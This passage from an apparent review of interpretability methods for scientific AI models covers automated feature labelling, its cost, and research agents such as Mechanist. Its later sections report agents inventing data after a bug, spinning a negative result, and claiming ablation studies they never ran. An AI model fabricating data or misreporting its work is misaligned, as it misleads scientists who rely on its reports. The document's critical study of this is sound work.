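Parkhamchuk and Payne tested such labels on text, where a wrong label is comparatively easy to spot. They checked the labels that Delphi, a widely used labelling program, produced for the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE. Judged by the researchers' own criteria, 19 labels failed in at least one way. Seven didn't capture when the feature was active, and seven more described the words that activated a feature when its effect on the next word was the better explanation. Three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. One of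 the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". Fifty features from one SAE give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

They then built an agent that writes test sentences, steers the model and revises its label. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At that rate, a dictionary the size of Biohub's would cost $6,400 to $28,000. On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% on automatic tests and Delphi's averaged 83.8%. Labels written by human interpretability experts averaged 67.6%.

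The low human score probably reflects the test more than the labels. A language model reads each label and guesses which sentences or words activate the feature, and it does best with short, simple labels. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on the sentence test, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that many features have no clean one-sentence description, because only the strongest activations look tidy and the great majority are weaker. A laboratory that chose labels by score could end up with ones that omit exceptions, such as a rare protein family that a biologist wants to study.

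*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes an agent that labels features in Gemma 2 models by testing competing hypotheses with targeted prompts. Its labels improved on those written in a single pass. This method would be harder to apply to proteins, since a researcher can't invent a realistic protein as easily as a sentence.

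### Is it worth the money?

Even a correct label is only a hypothesis until someone tests it in a laboratory, and there are far more hypotheses than anyone can test. Hu, Cheng and colleagues listed 169,859 clusters of possible unknown enzymes, but the seven broad enzyme classes in their breakdown cover only about 24,600 of them. Sequences are easy to retrieve for 60,661 of the clusters. They highlight 100 as the most promising, based on how much of each protein its known domains cover and on the variety of organisms. Neither criterion uses the SAE features, so testing all 100 would show whether the Atlas is a good place to look for enzymes, but not whether interpretability helped.

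A fair test would divide the same budget between candidates chosen with SAE features and candidates chosen by a standard method, and count how many of each turned out to be right. If 10% of the standard candidates and 20% of the SAE candidates are right, the laboratory would need to test about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Few laboratories could afford 400 experiments just to compare two ways of choosing candidates. Orgad and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives even where these are cheap. HypotheSAEs is a partial exception, because its developers reported the computing cost of each method, but no other costs.

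The standard method is sometimes hard to beat. BLASTp is free and runs quickly on an ordinary computer, and the ESMC features add most where it finds no match. A microbiologist with limited time would therefore sensibly run BLASTp first and use the features for the proteins it couldn't match.

Academic rewards don't encourage such comparisons. Orgad and colleagues argue that reviewers accept interpretability papers for new methods alone and may dismiss applications as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues classify several studies of scientific models as proposing concrete uses without testing them, but they count the AlphaZero teaching study among those that tested their proposals.

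Researchers in different fields also mean different things by "explanation". According to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, scientists want mechanisms and experimental confirmation, while machine-learning researchers concentrate on predictive performance and efficiency. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines an interpretable model as one whose inner workings people can understand, which includes whether they can see the code, read how the model was trained and retrain it. The definition deliberately leaves out knowledge of the subject, so a physicist could have a fully interpretable model and learn no physics from it.

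Most of these accounts come from people who build AI systems or study them. Orgad and colleagues drew partly on discussions at the 2025 workshop, and the participants in *PatchLens* were learning about language models. Neither source includes a survey of biologists, neuroscientists or linguists who had tried interpretability and given up. Such a survey would matter for funding, because a department without a programmer needs different help from one that trained an SAE and found that BLASTp was enough. The National Science Foundation's support for NDIF helps pay for running large models, but not for labelling features or testing them in a laboratory. Some organisations make up for a shortage of skills by working with a specialist company, as Prima Mente and the Mayo Clinic did with Goodfire, but they then depend on the company to check its own methods.

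### What AI agents can take over

AI agents can already do some of the programming. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes giving an agent the code to load Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asking it to find interesting features. The agent found a feature for ribosomal RNA, a component of the cell's protein-making machinery, that researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported. Agents also know some biology. Goodfire notes that an agent recognises the DNA triplets TAA, TAG and TGA as the signals that end a protein, while a machine learning specialist might see nothing special in them.

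Goodfire also found that its agents were too optimistic. Some invented data when a bug stopped them from finishing, and some accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from an error in the code. One called an $F_1$ score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", which Goodfire cites as a positive spin on a negative result, but Simon and Zou used 0.5 as their threshold for an interpretable feature. The right standard depends on how common the property is. If half the cases have it, a program that always answers yes scores 0.67, but if only 1% have it, the same program scores 0.02. Someone who knows the data has to decide which situation applies.

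Checking interpretability agents against published results can be unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain the parts of six circuits that people had already analysed. Its explanations seemed competitive with the human ones, but the underlying model had apparently memorised at least one of the papers and could guess other answers from superficial clues. A simpler system that read a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had named one component for attending to the previous word, but it attended most to that word in only 42% of 150 new examples.

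*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes AI agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. A scientist who reads only the agent's report would miss this, and one who can't read code couldn't check. Goodfire says human checking is now the main limit on how many agent experiments it can run.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these systems, which generates hypotheses, runs experiments with a library of 32 methods, and checks and revises its own work. The researchers asked it to test the claims of 16 recent interpretability papers without giving it the papers or their code. Three human experts scored it between 83% and 92% on four aspects of reliability, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code, a general programming agent. AI judges saw a smaller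 gap, which Wang and colleagues suggest is because the human experts noticed subtler errors in method.

They also asked Mechanist to make Evo 2 generate DNA for proteins with more alpha helix. Mechanist searched the feature descriptions of an existing SAE, chose a feature for helices and amplified it during generation. Across 900 sequences, the average predicted helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while amplifying a random feature as a control left it at 43.2%. Stronger steering raised the figure further but produced many sequences that no longer contained a valid gene. Mechanist did work that would otherwise need a programmer, but it relied on an SAE and labels that others had already made, and people supplied the goal and the measure of success.

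Helix content comes from structures predicted by ESMFold, and even the strictest filter kept structures with a confidence as low as 0.5 out of 1, which structural biologists usually consider low. Wang and colleagues recommend using Mechanist alongside a human scientist, who would set the goals and criteria. For this task, the scientist would also have to make some of the proteins and measure their helix content.
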